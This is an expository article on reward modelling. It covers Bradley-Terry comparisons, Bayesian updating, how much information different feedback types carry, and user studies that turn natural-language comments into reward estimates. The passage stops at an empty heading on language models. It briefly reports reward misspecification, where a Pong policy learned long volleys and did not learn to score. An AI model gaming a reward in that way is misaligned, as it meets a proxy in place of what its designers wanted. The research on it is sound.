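# Natural-language feedback in reward modelling, and how people choose what to comment on

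## How machines learn what people want from their choices

Reward modelling is the part of machine learning that estimates what people want, so that engineers can train a machine to do it. A reward model is a learned function that takes a piece of behaviour, such as a robot's movement or a chatbot's answer, and returns a number estimating how much a person wants it. The model usually learns from comparisons, in which a person picks the better of two options. People can also say in their own words what was good or bad. Such comments can carry more information than a choice, but using them fully requires some account of why the person mentioned one thing and left out another, and no general account exists.

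The idea of a reward comes from reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a program acts, receives a number (the reward) for what it did, and shifts its policy (the rule by which it picks actions) towards actions that bring higher rewards. In a video game, the score can serve as the reward. For most tasks somebody has to write one, and this is harder than it sounds. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. Its reward would have to be a formula over the robot's sensor readings, and a simple formula often gives high rewards to behaviour that isn't what the cook wanted.

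Language models can now write such formulas, with mixed results. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, asked one to write rewards for three simulated problems: setting lockdown rules in a pandemic, dosing insulin and driving on a highway. Giving the model an extremely detailed description of the goal often brought its reward no closer to the true one than giving it no description. People can also demonstrate a task instead of writing a formula, but only if they can perform it. Hardly anyone could steer the joints of a many-jointed robot through a backflip, even though plenty of people can recognise a good one.

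Researchers learn the reward from people's judgements. In the procedure of Christiano and colleagues, a person watches pairs of clips of a policy's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better clip in each pair. A neural network, called the reward model, learns to predict those picks. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the policy to earn higher scores from the reward model, which produces new clips to compare. These steps have to keep running together. When the researchers gathered all the comparisons at the start, the reward model captured only part of the goal, and in the game Pong the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long volleys.

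### A reward made of features

The simplest reward model is a weighted sum. Its ingredients are features, meaning describable properties of an option on which the reward may depend:

R(ξ) = w · φ(ξ) = w₁φ₁(ξ) + w₂φ₂(ξ) + …

Here ξ is the option, φ(ξ) is the list of its feature values, and w is the list of reward weights, which set how much each feature adds to or subtracts from the total. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) uses this form for a simulated robot arm that carries a cup of coffee over a cluttered table. Four of the features matter to the task: the distance to a laptop, the distance to a person, the height above the table and how upright the cup stays.

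A weighted sum cannot express every preference. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (2020) calls this linear form "very limiting" and replaces it with a more flexible one, and Christiano and colleagues used neural networks with no hand-picked features. But the linear form has a large advantage for thinking about comments, because each weight belongs to a feature that a person could name.

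A smaller version of the coffee task has two features. Speed is 1 if the robot moves fast and 0 if it moves slowly. Closeness is 1 if the cup passes near the laptop and 0 if it stays well away. The robot's owner watches a fast, close motion and a slow, distant one, and picks the second.

To learn from that pick, the robot needs a rule that connects weights to choices. The standard rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

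P(A preferred to B | w) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

The formula depends only on the gap between the two rewards. With no gap, the person is equally likely to pick either option. A gap of 2 gives the better option an 88% chance of being picked, and a gap of 4 gives it 98%, so the formula allows for mistakes but makes them rarer as the gap grows. Elo ratings in chess work in a similar way, using the difference between two players' ratings to predict who is likely to win.

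Suppose the owner's weights are 0 for speed and −2 for closeness. The slow, distant motion scores 0 and the fast, close one scores −2, so she chooses the slow, distant one with probability 0.88. The scores and the probability are the same if her weights are −2 and 0, meaning that she dislikes speed and has no view on the laptop. Weights of −1 and −1 also give 0.88, as do +1 and −3, which describe an owner who likes speed but is very worried about her laptop. Even if she repeated this choice a thousand times, the results would determine only the sum of the two weights.

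When different rewards predict the same data, a learner cannot use the data to tell them apart. Statisticians call this a failure of identification. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) describes it geometrically for a person who makes no mistakes. Each comparison divides the space of possible reward weights in half with a flat boundary, ruling out the weight vectors on one side and leaving all those on the other. A feature with the same value in both options cancels when one option's reward is subtracted from the other's, so a learner that sees a choice between two paths to the same destination learns nothing about the value of getting there.

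### Keeping track of the candidates

Bayesian updating is the usual way to track which weights remain plausible after a piece of evidence. The learner starts with a list of candidate weights and a degree of belief in each. For each candidate, it calculates how probable the observed feedback would be if those were the person's real weights, and multiplies its belief by that probability. It then rescales the results so that they add up to one. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021) writes this update as p(w | I) ∝ p(I | w) p(w), where w is the weights and I is the person's feedback.

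The robot starts with five candidates and a 20% belief in each. The owner makes the choice above. She then sees a second pair of motions and picks a fast one that stays away from the laptop over a slow one that passes near it.

| Candidate (speed, closeness) | Probability of first choice | Belief after it | Probability of second choice | Belief after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minds closeness only (0, −2) | 88% | 24.2% | 88% | 34.5% |
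| Minds speed only (−2, 0) | 88% | 24.2% | 12% | 4.7% |
| Minds both (−1, −1) | 88% | 24.2% | 50% | 19.6% |
| Likes speed, minds closeness (+1, −3) | 88% | 24.2% | 98% | 38.5% |
| Likes both (+1, +1) | 12% | 3.3% | 50% | 2.7% |

The first choice makes it very unlikely that the owner likes both, but it doesn't help distinguish between the other four candidates. After the second choice, the robot assigns about 93% probability to candidates who want the cup kept away from the laptop. The owner's preference about speed is still uncertain. The robot assigns 41% to an owner who likes it, 35% to one who is indifferent and 24% to one who dislikes it.

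A third pair that differed only in speed would help a lot, and much of the research on comparisons is about how to find such pairs. In the version of their method that assumes people choose without error, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues look for pairs on which the weights that still fit the earlier choices disagree, because the answer to any other pair is already known. Merker and colleagues choose the pair whose answer should reduce the uncertainty most.

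Some ambiguity does not need to be removed. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) note in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that Bradley-Terry fitting determines scores only up to a constant, because adding the same number to every score leaves the differences between them unchanged. For a language model, the constant can even differ from prompt to prompt, and Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pointwise or Pairwise* that such a term changes neither the comparisons nor the best policy. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) give a general test in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, by which ambiguity is harmless when every reward that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended use. If the robot only ever has to choose between a fast, close motion and a slow, distant one, any of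 the first four candidates will lead it to choose the slow, distant one. Once it can also move fast and keep its distance, the candidates lead to different choices, because the owner who likes speed would want the fast delivery and the owner who minds only speed would not.

Skalse and colleagues show that, with unlimited data, a person whose errors follow the Bradley-Terry model reveals more about the reward than a person who never errs. The frequency of the errors shows how much two options differ in reward, whereas perfect choices show only which option has the higher reward.

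### How comparisons became the standard

Before 2017, researchers had trained systems on rankings, mostly for small problems. Christiano and colleagues then showed that the approach could train large neural networks. On eight simulated robotics tasks, a policy trained on 700 human comparisons did nearly as well as one trained on the true reward. In a separate task, 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time, taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. The researchers preferred comparisons to scores because people gave them more consistently. In their tests, learning from comparisons worked much better than learning from scores on the robotics tasks, but neither method consistently won on Atari games.

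The same recipe, under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became a standard way to train language models. In *Lecture 8* of his RLHF course, Lambert calls the pairwise comparison "a convention, not a law" and lists written critiques among the alternatives. He describes critiques as a richer signal that is harder to collect and that developers seldom use extensively.

Pukdee and colleagues proved that if people's choices follow a Bradley-Terry model, fitting one recovers the right choice probabilities for the pairs that the data cover. If they do not, the result is the closest Bradley-Terry approximation, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data, so the learned reward depends partly on which pairs people were shown. Real choices do depart from the model. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes people who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A,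 a cycle that no single score can reproduce. This can happen when a different feature dominates each comparison.

It is also hard to learn how strongly people prefer one answer to another, and their occasional mistaken choices help little in practice. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) compares two corrections to a chatbot's answer, one that fixes an obvious spelling error and one that removes dangerous medical advice. Nearly everybody prefers the corrected version in both cases, so the Bradley-Terry model, which infers the strength of a preference from how often people choose each answer, assigns the two improvements the same importance. Most datasets also hold only one judgement per pair, so this frequency cannot be measured. Whitfill and Slocum proved that no method restricted to comparisons can always find the model its developer would like best. They also collected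 over 25,000 judgements of how much an annotator would pay for the better answer. A model trained on those amounts predicted held-out amounts with 56% less squared error than one trained only on choices. Some of that advantage arose because the test used the same kind of data as the first model's training.

*The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) shows that even with endless, error-free comparisons, there is always some goal for which training falls well short of the best achievable model. This is a worst-case theorem about a simplified picture of language models, and comparisons work well enough for much ordinary training. Still, a comparison records which answer a person chose, but not why. According to *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a reward model relies on statistical patterns in place of the missing reasons. If the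 better answers in a dataset tend to be polite, for example, the model may give politeness more weight everywhere, including where it had nothing to do with the choice.

### When the owner speaks

Asking for the reason seems the obvious remedy. Suppose the robot carries the coffee quickly and close to the laptop. The owner has no second motion to compare it with and says "too close to the laptop".

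To learn from a comment, as from a comparison, a Bayesian learner needs the probability of the feedback under each candidate set of reward weights. This is easy to calculate for a comparison, because there are only two possible answers and a formula for how people choose between them. Comments don't come from a fixed list, so the owner could have said "slow down", "careful", "too fast and too close", or nothing. The learner therefore needs a comment model, which assigns a probability to each possible comment given the person's reward weights and what she saw. Linguists call this a speaker model.

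Jeon and colleagues treat every kind of feedback, from a push to the press of an off switch, as a choice from a set of things the person could have done, and assume that people are more likely to choose options with higher reward. They note that language is harder to fit into this scheme because the reward scores motions, so a sentence such as "Do not go over the water" must be linked to motions before it can have a reward. They also warn that when the set of alternatives is only implicit, a learner may assume the wrong set and draw worse conclusions about the reward.

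Even a choice made without comment depends on what the person noticed. Merker and colleagues add an attention number for each feature to the Bradley-Terry formula. When that number is zero, the person chooses as if the feature did not exist, so her choice is no evidence about the feature's weight.

*Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) studied people who push a robot arm to correct it during a task. A push meant to change one feature usually changes others too, and a robot that treats the whole push as intended learns things its user never meant to teach. The proposed remedy was to update only the feature that best matched the push. In our example, the owner named the laptop, so the robot already knows which feature she meant. But the robot was also moving fast, and she did not mention that. Perhaps she likes the speed, has no view on it, or dislikes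 it but minds the laptop more. She may also have been watching the laptop and not noticed how fast the cup was moving. Her comment therefore leaves open what the robot should believe about speed.

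## Deciding whether to collect comments, and how to ask for them

The robot can learn which feature bothered its owner from her comment, but not from her choice between two motions. Information theory can quantify this advantage by measuring how much each answer reduces the robot's uncertainty.

### How much information an answer can carry

Information is measured in bits. A learner gains one bit from a yes-or-no answer when it thought both answers equally likely. An answer that can take N forms carries at most log₂ N bits, so a comparison with two possible answers carries at most 1 bit. Suppose the coffee robot has eight features and the owner's comment calls one of them good or bad. She has 16 possible messages, so her comment carries at most log₂ 16 = 4 bits. The robot would need at least four comparisons to gain 4 bits.

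The same calculation gives a ceiling for other kinds of feedback.

| Feedback | Possible answers | Ceiling | What the designer must supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 2 | 1 bit | Two options to show together |
| Rating from one to five | 5 | 2.3 bits | A scale, and a way to handle people who use it differently |
| Comparison, plus which of eight features mattered most | 16 | 4 bits | A list of features that people understand |
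| Comment calling one of eight features good or bad | 16 | 4 bits | A way to link words to features, and a comment model |
| Ranking of four options | 24 | 4.6 bits | Four options to show together |
| Comment judging two of eight features | 112 | 6.8 bits | The same as for the shorter comment |

A learner reaches these ceilings only if every answer is equally likely and depends on nothing except the person's reward weights. The actual gain is the mutual information between the answer a and the weights w:

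I(w; a) = H(a) − H(a | w)

H(a) is the entropy of the answer, or how unpredictable it is before the person gives it. H(a | w) is how unpredictable it would still be, on average, to somebody who already knew the person's weights. Subtracting H(a | w) from H(a) removes the unpredictability that comes from slips, moods or chance. In *Beyond Labels*, Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026) estimate this difference to decide what to ask next. This steers their program away from questions with predictable answers and from questions whose answers are mostly noise, such as whether the word "table" is positive or negative.

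A comparison usually provides much less than 1 bit of information. The robot began with five equally likely candidates for the owner's weights, and four of them predicted her first choice, so that choice provided about 0.3 bits on average.

Comments lose information in similar ways. Suppose the robot is already 90% sure that the owner will say it went too close to the laptop, and spreads the remaining 10% evenly over the other 15 messages. Her comment can then carry at most 0.86 of a bit, which is less than the maximum for a comparison. Ambiguous wording also loses information, since "Careful!" could refer to the speed or to the laptop. If every wording fits two features equally well, the robot can distinguish only 8 messages instead of 16, and the maximum falls from 4 bits to 3.

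The largest loss may come from how people choose what to mention. Suppose one of the 16 messages describes what matters most to the owner, and the robot has no idea which. Half the time she gives that message, and the other half she comments on whatever caught her eye, which could be any of the 16. The gain drops from 4 bits to about 1.2. A comparison in which she picks the better option 88% of the time gives at most 0.47 of a bit, so the comment still gives more information, but by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 4. These figures also assume that the robot knows how often she gets distracted. If it wrongly assumed that she always mentions what matters most, it would become far too confident after a single comment.

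Real comments can also contain more information than these short messages. A person can state a general rule that applies to options she has never seen. Kobalczyk, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LILO* on problems such as choosing the dimensions of a car, where a program tries a few designs, collects feedback and tries again. Averaged over ten problems, one message per round could do better than 8 to 16 comparisons or exact scores per round, though the advantage shrank as feedback accumulated. However, the commenter was a language model with a written description of the true preferences, so it could state the trade-offs correctly. Few people could describe their own preferences that well, so the result is closer to an upper limit than to a forecast for real users.

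### Asking which feature mattered

A designer who wants to know the reason for a choice can ask for it without collecting free-form comments. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, showed people two ways for a simulated car to drive and asked which they preferred. They then asked which of seven features, including the car's speed and its distance from other cars, was most responsible for the preference.

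To learn from the second answer, they assumed that people are more likely to name a feature if it accounts for more of the difference in reward between the two options, A and B:

P(f | w, A, B) = exp(β |w_f (φ_f(A) − φ_f(B))|) / Σ_j exp(β |w_j (φ_j(A) − φ_j(B))|)

In this small comment model, the person can comment only by naming a feature. The number β sets how reliable she is. When β is zero, she names a feature at random, and when it is very high, she always names the one that contributed most.

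The coffee robot can use the same formula. The owner preferred the slow, distant motion to the fast, close one, and she now says she chose it because of closeness to the laptop. With β set to 1, an owner who minds only closeness would give this answer 88% of the time, one who minds both features equally 50%, and one who minds only speed 12%. After the comparison alone, each of these three candidates had a probability of 24%. After the answer, their probabilities are 36%, 20% and 5%. The robot reached almost the same beliefs from its second comparison, but here the owner did not have to watch another pair of motions. An owner who likes speed but minds closeness is also at 36%, so the robot still can't tell whether the owner likes speed or is indifferent to it.

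Basu and colleagues tested the method with ten students. Each answered 20 plain comparisons and 20 with an added feature question, and the program learned one reward from each set. When the students later chose between the resulting driving styles in new scenes, they picked the one learned with feature questions 74% of the time.

The extra question also seemed to make the comparisons more reliable. In a pilot study, the estimated reliability of people's choices was 5.65 with feature questions and 1.6 without them, on the same kind of scale as β. This may be partly because the program chose pairs that differed in only a few features, which makes both questions easier. In simulations, learning improved when users could answer "I don't know", but it got worse again when the researchers made the model that chose the questions more realistic by including that option.

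Feature questions add work for the person, which *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024) measured in a user study. The designer must also list the features in advance, in terms that users understand. If the list leaves out spills, the owner can't report one, but in a free comment she can say that the cup is dripping.

The same limit applies to written text. *Bridging the Gap* (Fernandes, Madaan and colleagues, 2023), a survey of feedback on language generation, gives the example of a summary that leaves out half of its source. Rated on separate aspects, the summary gets 1 for fluency and 0.7 for relevance. A comment on it reads "Misses the ethical concerns." A learner can tell from the 0.7 that something is wrong with the content, but not what to add.

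### Ratings and rankings

People can rate each option on its own, so they can report that two options are both bad. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) point out in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* that someone comparing the two has no way to report this.

Ratings are also quick. In *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), 20 people judged clips of simulated robots, either rating single clips as good or bad or choosing between two. They made 14 ratings a minute but only 8.7 comparisons, and they found the comparisons more demanding. The robots trained on ratings did about as well as those trained on comparisons, or better. A finer scale can work better, but only if people can use it consistently. When one of the researchers did the rating, scales with three to seven levels worked better than scales with two or eight. Ratings are less suited to fine distinctions,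 because two clips with the same rating count as equally good in training.

People use rating scales differently. Kharyal and colleagues let eight participants choose how many rating levels to use, and their choices ranged from 4 to 12. The method learns only from the order of one person's ratings, so it does not need a common scale. Participants reported a low workload (2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7), but the study had no group that gave comparisons or comments instead.

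A person's standard can also change during training. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), participants trained a virtual dog after seeing how well it already performed. Their feedback tended to be positive if the dog had been bad at the task before, and negative otherwise. Comments such as "good" or "much better" probably shift in the same way. Comparisons are less affected because the person judges both options together.

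Rankings extend comparisons to more options. The usual formula, the Plackett-Luce model, treats a ranking as a series of choices in which the person picks the best option, then the best of those left, and so on. For a ranking of A over B over C, the probability is

P(A, B, C) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B) + e^R(C)) × e^R(B) / (e^R(B) + e^R(C))

With two options this becomes the Bradley-Terry model. A ranking of three, four or five options implies the results of 3, 6 or 10 comparisons, as Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026) note in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*. They add that people can find it hard to rank options that differ only slightly, which is one reason comparisons have stayed popular. In their experiments, a language model that accepts images did the ranking.

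Getting more information per answer does not always save time. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues timed people judging whether words have positive or negative associations. Labelling one word took about 4.4 seconds, picking the most positive of four words and labelling it took 6.5, and ranking four words took 17.3. In simulations built from recorded human scores, their program reached 75% accuracy after 1,310 labels, 468 picks or 191 rankings. Multiplying these out gives roughly 95 minutes of labelling, 51 of picking or 55 of ranking, so ranking took slightly longer than picking despite needing fewer than half as many answers. The researchers recommend choosing questions by bits of information per second, which makes the best question depend on the interface. Their estimates favoured ranking ten words at once with their own interface, but picking one of two with different response times.

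By a rough estimate, typed comments could do worse than comparisons on this measure. At 40 words a minute, a 17-word comment takes about 25 seconds to type, while the people comparing robot clips needed about 7 seconds per choice. The comment would have to be worth more than three and a half comparisons to make up for the typing time, and the distracted owner's comment was worth about two and a half. Speaking would help because it is faster than typing. Typing time also hardly matters when each new behaviour takes much longer to produce, and a physical robot may need a minute to carry the coffee across the room. Kobalczyk and colleagues also caution that the mental effort of answering a question in words is hard to compare with the effort of a rating or a comparison.

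### A direct test of comments against comparisons

*From Words To Rewards* (Martín-Urcelay, Krause and Ramponi, 2026) compared the two with 26 participants, most of them university students. Each participant saw a room drawn as a grid of 5 by 10 squares, with a grey path leading from a circle to a star. An agent (a program that acts) had to follow this path but could not see it. Each run had four rounds. In each round, the agent took ten steps, each up or to the right, and the participant then gave feedback on its route.

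In the comment condition, participants wrote whatever they liked about the route. The language model GPT-4o received the comment, the route and the positions of household objects placed in the room as landmarks, and used the comment to label individual squares as on or off the path. The agent updated its reward estimates for those squares, then took the route with the highest estimated reward. In the comparison condition, participants picked the better of two routes, and the agent applied the result to every square on which the routes differed.

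Many of the first comments were useless to the agent. One participant wrote "follow the gray path until you reach the star", but the agent had no data on where either was. Another told it to go back to its first attempt, which the language model had no record of. A third wrote "go up more on the right", which described a movement, but the learner could only store whether a square was good.

The researchers then gave some participants two short paragraphs of instructions. They asked them to comment on particular steps or on places near the furniture, saying whether each was good or bad. They also told them not to compare attempts, mention the path or the star, or give directions such as "turn right". One participant who had read the instructions approved the first two steps and directed the agent "above the clock and then through the toilet".

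With instructions, the agent learned to follow the path perfectly in 13 of 51 runs (25.5%). It never did so in the 45 runs with uninstructed comments or the 56 runs with comparisons. A fourth group, which gave only an overall verdict such as "amazing" or "horrible", also had no perfect runs.

Comparisons scored zero on the test of perfection, but they could hardly have scored much higher after four rounds. Ten steps with two options each allow up to 1,024 routes, although the edges of the grid rule some out. Four comparisons have only 16 possible sets of answers, so they can lead the agent to at most 16 final routes from any given start. The average number of wrong steps is a fairer measure, and instructed comments did significantly better than comparisons on that too (p = 0.0024). Uninstructed comments did not differ significantly from comparisons (p = 0.55). The tests treated the runs as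 separate experiments even though each participant contributed several, so they probably overstate the certainty somewhat.

Label accuracy differed less than success rates did. Labels from instructed comments were correct 70.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for labels from comparisons. But a comparison spreads one judgement over many squares, while a comment can pick out the squares that matter, including ones the agent has never visited. This probably explains why instructed comments matched the 25% success rate of a simulated agent that received the correct label for every square on its route.

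Two further tests used a simulated robot arm and a simulated Rubik's cube. The arm had to reach a target, and ten comments raised its reward by 40%. With ten comparisons, it kept repeating a motion while fully bent, and it needed many more comparisons to get near the target. On the cube, ten comments were enough for an agent to make an orange X on the front face, while ten comparisons brought no meaningful improvement. An agent trained on the true reward got stuck with only three of the X's five orange squares in place.

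These two results are much weaker evidence about ordinary users. One of the researchers gave the feedback and so knew exactly what the system could interpret. The comments on the cube also stated outright that the front should show an orange X, and a goal described that precisely leaves little preference to infer.

### What instructions change

Comments averaged about 17 words with or without instructions, but labels taken from instructed comments were 19.1% more accurate. Using a better language model only partly made up for a lack of instructions. The best model that Martín-Urcelay and colleagues tried ended with an average error of 4.5 steps on uninstructed comments, close to the weakest model's 4.7 on instructed ones. Current models are stronger than any of these and would probably recover more from an imprecise comment, but they still couldn't locate a star missing from their input.

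Before collecting comments, a designer should find out what the learner can observe and tell commenters about it. Shared landmarks or time stamps help commenters point to what they mean. The designer should also expect some manual work, as the researchers had to write a separate prompt by hand for each of their three tasks.

Instructions can also change what people choose to mention, which matters because a learner may draw conclusions from that choice. In the grid study, positive labels outnumbered negative ones only when people had instructions, and agreement between participants' labels rose from 0.10 to 0.22 on a scale where 1 means identical. Either change could mean that people were mentioning different things. But the researchers counted labels after GPT-4o had interpreted the comments, so part of the change may be that GPT-4o missed fewer remarks when people had instructions.

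Studies of other kinds of annotation make the concern more serious. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (2022) examined the sample answers that crowdworkers see before writing data for language tasks. On average, 72.7% of a dataset's samples shared one dominant word pattern, which workers can end up copying. If the coffee robot's instructions include the sample comment "too close to the laptop", more owners will probably mention the laptop, whether or not it matters most to them.

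In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) deliberately changed how people gave feedback. Participants compared short stretches of play in a driving game. A person can judge a stretch by the points it earned or by how close each move came to the best one available, and a learner has to assume one of these rules. After people were trained in a rule, their choices followed it closely. Rewording the question also helped, but only for some rules and settings. When asked to apply their rule in a new domain, people trained in one of the rules no longer followed it, possibly because the procedure was too tiring.

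The researchers wanted to change how people express a preference without changing the preference itself. This aim is easier to defend for comparisons, where the designer has already decided what the person will judge, than for comments, where the person decides and her choice is part of the evidence. If the instructions ask about speed, a later remark about speed is weaker evidence that she cares about it.

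Designers can limit the damage by giving instructions about form and avoiding hints about topic. For example, the instruction "Say which moment you mean" helps the robot interpret a remark without suggesting what to complain about. If examples are necessary, they can cover many features and vary from person to person. The comment model should also be fitted to comments from people who read the same instructions, because instructions may change how likely people are to mention each feature.

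### When comparisons are the better choice

Comparisons are safer than comments when people can recognise what they want but can't put it into words. Someone may know at once which of two gaits looks more natural without being able to say why. If asked for a comment, that person may mention whatever is easiest to describe.

Comparisons also suit the late stages of training, when the remaining options are all good and differ only slightly. General comments have provided most of their benefit by then, and in the LILO experiments comparisons caught up with comments over successive rounds. Collecting comments first and comparisons afterwards therefore seems sensible, though none of these studies tested that order with people.

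If judgements come from a large and changing crowd, there may be no time to teach each person what the learner can interpret. The grid study suggests that comments from people who haven't been taught this offer little or no advantage, and comments take longer to give.

Finally, comparisons are preferable when the designer has no trustworthy model of how people comment. Comparisons can be modelled with Bradley-Terry, whose failures researchers have studied for decades. A cautious designer can use only what the words of a comment state, but this discards the information in what the person left out.

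## Turning a comment into evidence about the reward

Even a learner that uses only the words of a comment has to turn them into numbers. For the coffee robot, "too close to the laptop" has to become a change in the weight on closeness, with a direction and a size. Researchers call linking words to the features, actions or moments they refer to "grounding". In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2021) built a learner that tries to ground whatever a person chooses to say.

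### Sentiment and target

The experiment used a two-player game. The learner has eight seconds to steer a robot around a screen and collect coloured shapes, each worth between −10 and 10 points. Only the teacher can see these values. The teacher watches the robot and then sends the learner chat messages. The shapes are circles, squares or triangles in pink, blue or yellow, which makes nine kinds. Each kind is a feature, and the learner has to work out its weight.

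The method splits a message into a sentiment, meaning a number for how positive or negative it is, and a target, meaning the features it is about. Companies analyse customer reviews in the same way, under the name aspect-based sentiment analysis. The learner then assumes that the sentiment equals the reward of the target, apart from some random noise:

ζ = f · w + noise

Here ζ is the sentiment, w is the list of reward weights, and f lists each feature's share of the target, with the shares adding up to one. Linear regression then finds the weights that best explain a series of comments.

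How the learner fills in f depends on the form of the comment. Evaluative comments judge what the learner did, imperative comments name something it should have done, and descriptive comments are about the features themselves. These examples come from the game:

| Comment | Form | Target | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Keep it up excellent" | Evaluative | Objects the robot just collected | +17 |
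| "Not a good move" | Evaluative | Objects the robot just collected | −10 |
| "Top left would have been better" | Imperative | Objects in the top left corner | +17 |
| "The light-blue squares are high valued" | Descriptive | Blue squares | +13 |
| "I think Yellow is bad" | Descriptive | Yellow objects | −16 |

If the robot collected three blue squares and a yellow circle, "good job" counts as 75% about blue squares and 25% about yellow circles. The same words would have a different target if the robot had collected a different mix of objects.

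Sumers and colleagues did most of this with simple tools. They measured sentiment with VADER, a program that scores social media posts using a word list and a few rules, and multiplied its score by 30. A small classifier, trained on 685 hand-labelled messages, identified each message's form. They used search patterns to find mentions of corners, colours and shapes, including synonyms such as "magenta" for pink.

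The regression records an imperative comment such as "Top left would have been better" as praise for one route, although the comment compares two. This could mislead the coffee robot. Suppose it moves fast and close to the laptop, and the owner says "you should have gone round the back". The route round the back is just as fast but stays away from the laptop, so its speed is 1 and its closeness is 0. The regression would attribute all her approval to speed, which she never mentioned. Treating the comment as a comparison would avoid this mistake, because the equal speeds cancel when the robot subtracts one route's features from the other's.

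### One update by hand

The learner starts with a normal distribution for each weight, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 25 (a standard deviation of 5). This puts about 95% of the probability between −10 and 10. The noise has a variance of 0.5.

The teacher now says that the light-blue squares are high valued. The sentiment is +13 and the whole target is one feature, so the update is

new mean = 25 / (25 + 0.5) × 13 ≈ 12.7

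new variance = (25 × 0.5) / (25 + 0.5) ≈ 0.49

After a single comment, the learner is very confident about blue squares but overestimates their value, since no object is worth more than 10 points. The strength of someone's wording is a poor measure of reward in points, but the learner can still choose well if its estimates put the objects in the right order. The learner averages in further comments, so if the teacher's next remark about blue squares had a sentiment of +5, the estimate would fall to 8.9.

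An evaluative comment is usually harder to interpret. Suppose the robot collects one blue square and one yellow circle, and the teacher writes "not a good move", with a sentiment of −10. Each object has a share of one half. The estimates for both weights fall to −9.6, but each still has a variance of about 13. The learner can now estimate the average of the two weights well but has learned nothing about their difference. The coffee robot had the same problem after its owner's first choice, which determined only the sum of two weights.

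The small noise variance also makes the learner sensitive to misread comments. If it reads three comments about blue squares correctly, each with a sentiment of +13, its estimate is 12.9. If it misreads one of the three as −13, the estimate drops to 4.3. A normal distribution with a variance of 0.5 gives an error of that size almost no probability, so the learner makes no allowance for having misread a comment.

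### What the teachers said

Sumers and colleagues studied how people comment by pairing 208 people as teachers and learners. Each of the 104 pairs played ten rounds, with a new set of objects in each round. Teachers could write anything, and the researchers kept even the irrelevant and frustrated messages.

About 63% of rounds contained evaluative comments, 6% imperative ones and 34% descriptive ones. These percentages are estimates because the researchers used their classifier to count the comments, and they add up to more than 100% because some teachers used several forms in one round. Imperative comments were probably rare because it is easier to say which objects are good than to spell out the best route.

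Teachers began the game by describing the objects and shifted toward praise and criticism as the learners improved. The trend reversed in the sixth round, when learners scored poorly. What people say therefore depends both on what they want and on how well the learner is doing. A robot that already performs well may receive mostly "good job", which doesn't identify the feature that earned the praise.

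### Three learners and a human baseline

The researchers then recruited 148 new participants to teach three artificial learners. The literal learner used the regression as described above. The second was a small neural network, trained on the earlier games to predict the teacher's weights directly from a message and the objects collected. The third was a pragmatic learner, meaning one that also draws conclusions from how the person chose to comment. It used the regression with two extra rules:

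- If a comment had no detectable sentiment, the learner assumed a sentiment of +15.
- After each update, the learner made a second one with a sentiment of −30 for all the features outside the comment's target.

A score of 100 means earning the maximum points in every round. The researchers also replayed the messages from the human pairs to each artificial learner.

| Learner | Replayed messages | Live teachers |
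|---|---|---|
| Literal | 30.6 | 34.7 |
| Neural network | 25.3 | 35.0 |
| Pragmatic | 38.2 | 42.8 |
| Human | – | 44.3 |

Across live and replayed games, the pragmatic learner scored an estimated 7.8 points more than the literal one, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.7 to 12.9. The neural network's scores did not differ clearly from the literal learner's. Live teaching had no significant overall advantage over replayed messages, but learners improved faster with it, probably because a live teacher can respond to the learner's latest mistake.

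The pragmatic learner's score was within 1.5 points of the human learners' score, but this is weak evidence of how well each understood the comments. Some differences between them favoured the humans and others favoured the programs. Human learners saw their score and bonus after every round, so they could learn something about the objects' values even if they ignored the teacher. The artificial learners had only the messages and their own routes. However, people had to steer with arrow keys against the clock and may have lost points through clumsiness, while the programs just selected the route they estimated to be best. Some human learners also paid no attention to their teachers.

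It is also unclear why the pragmatic learner did better than the literal one, because it had both extra rules at once. The rule about missing sentiment could account for much of the gain by itself. Teachers often wrote just "pink circles", meaning that pink circles were good. The literal learner scores this as a sentiment of 0 and infers with near certainty that pink circles are worth nothing. But the rule about unmentioned features could also help, since a teacher who names the best objects has often left out the bad ones.

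A further experiment doesn't separate the effects of the rules either. The researchers drew messages at random from all the human teachers and gave each learner only one form of comment. With descriptive comments, the pragmatic learner scored 58.2, the neural network 53.2 and the literal learner 40.6. The extra rules helped most with this form, but descriptive comments are both the most likely to lack a sentiment word and the ones that leave most features unmentioned.

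The network made most of its errors on kinds of message that were rare in its training data, such as descriptive comments with a negative sentiment. It also did much better on messages from many teachers than on messages from one, which suggests that it handled individual teachers' habits of speech poorly.

### Language models as readers

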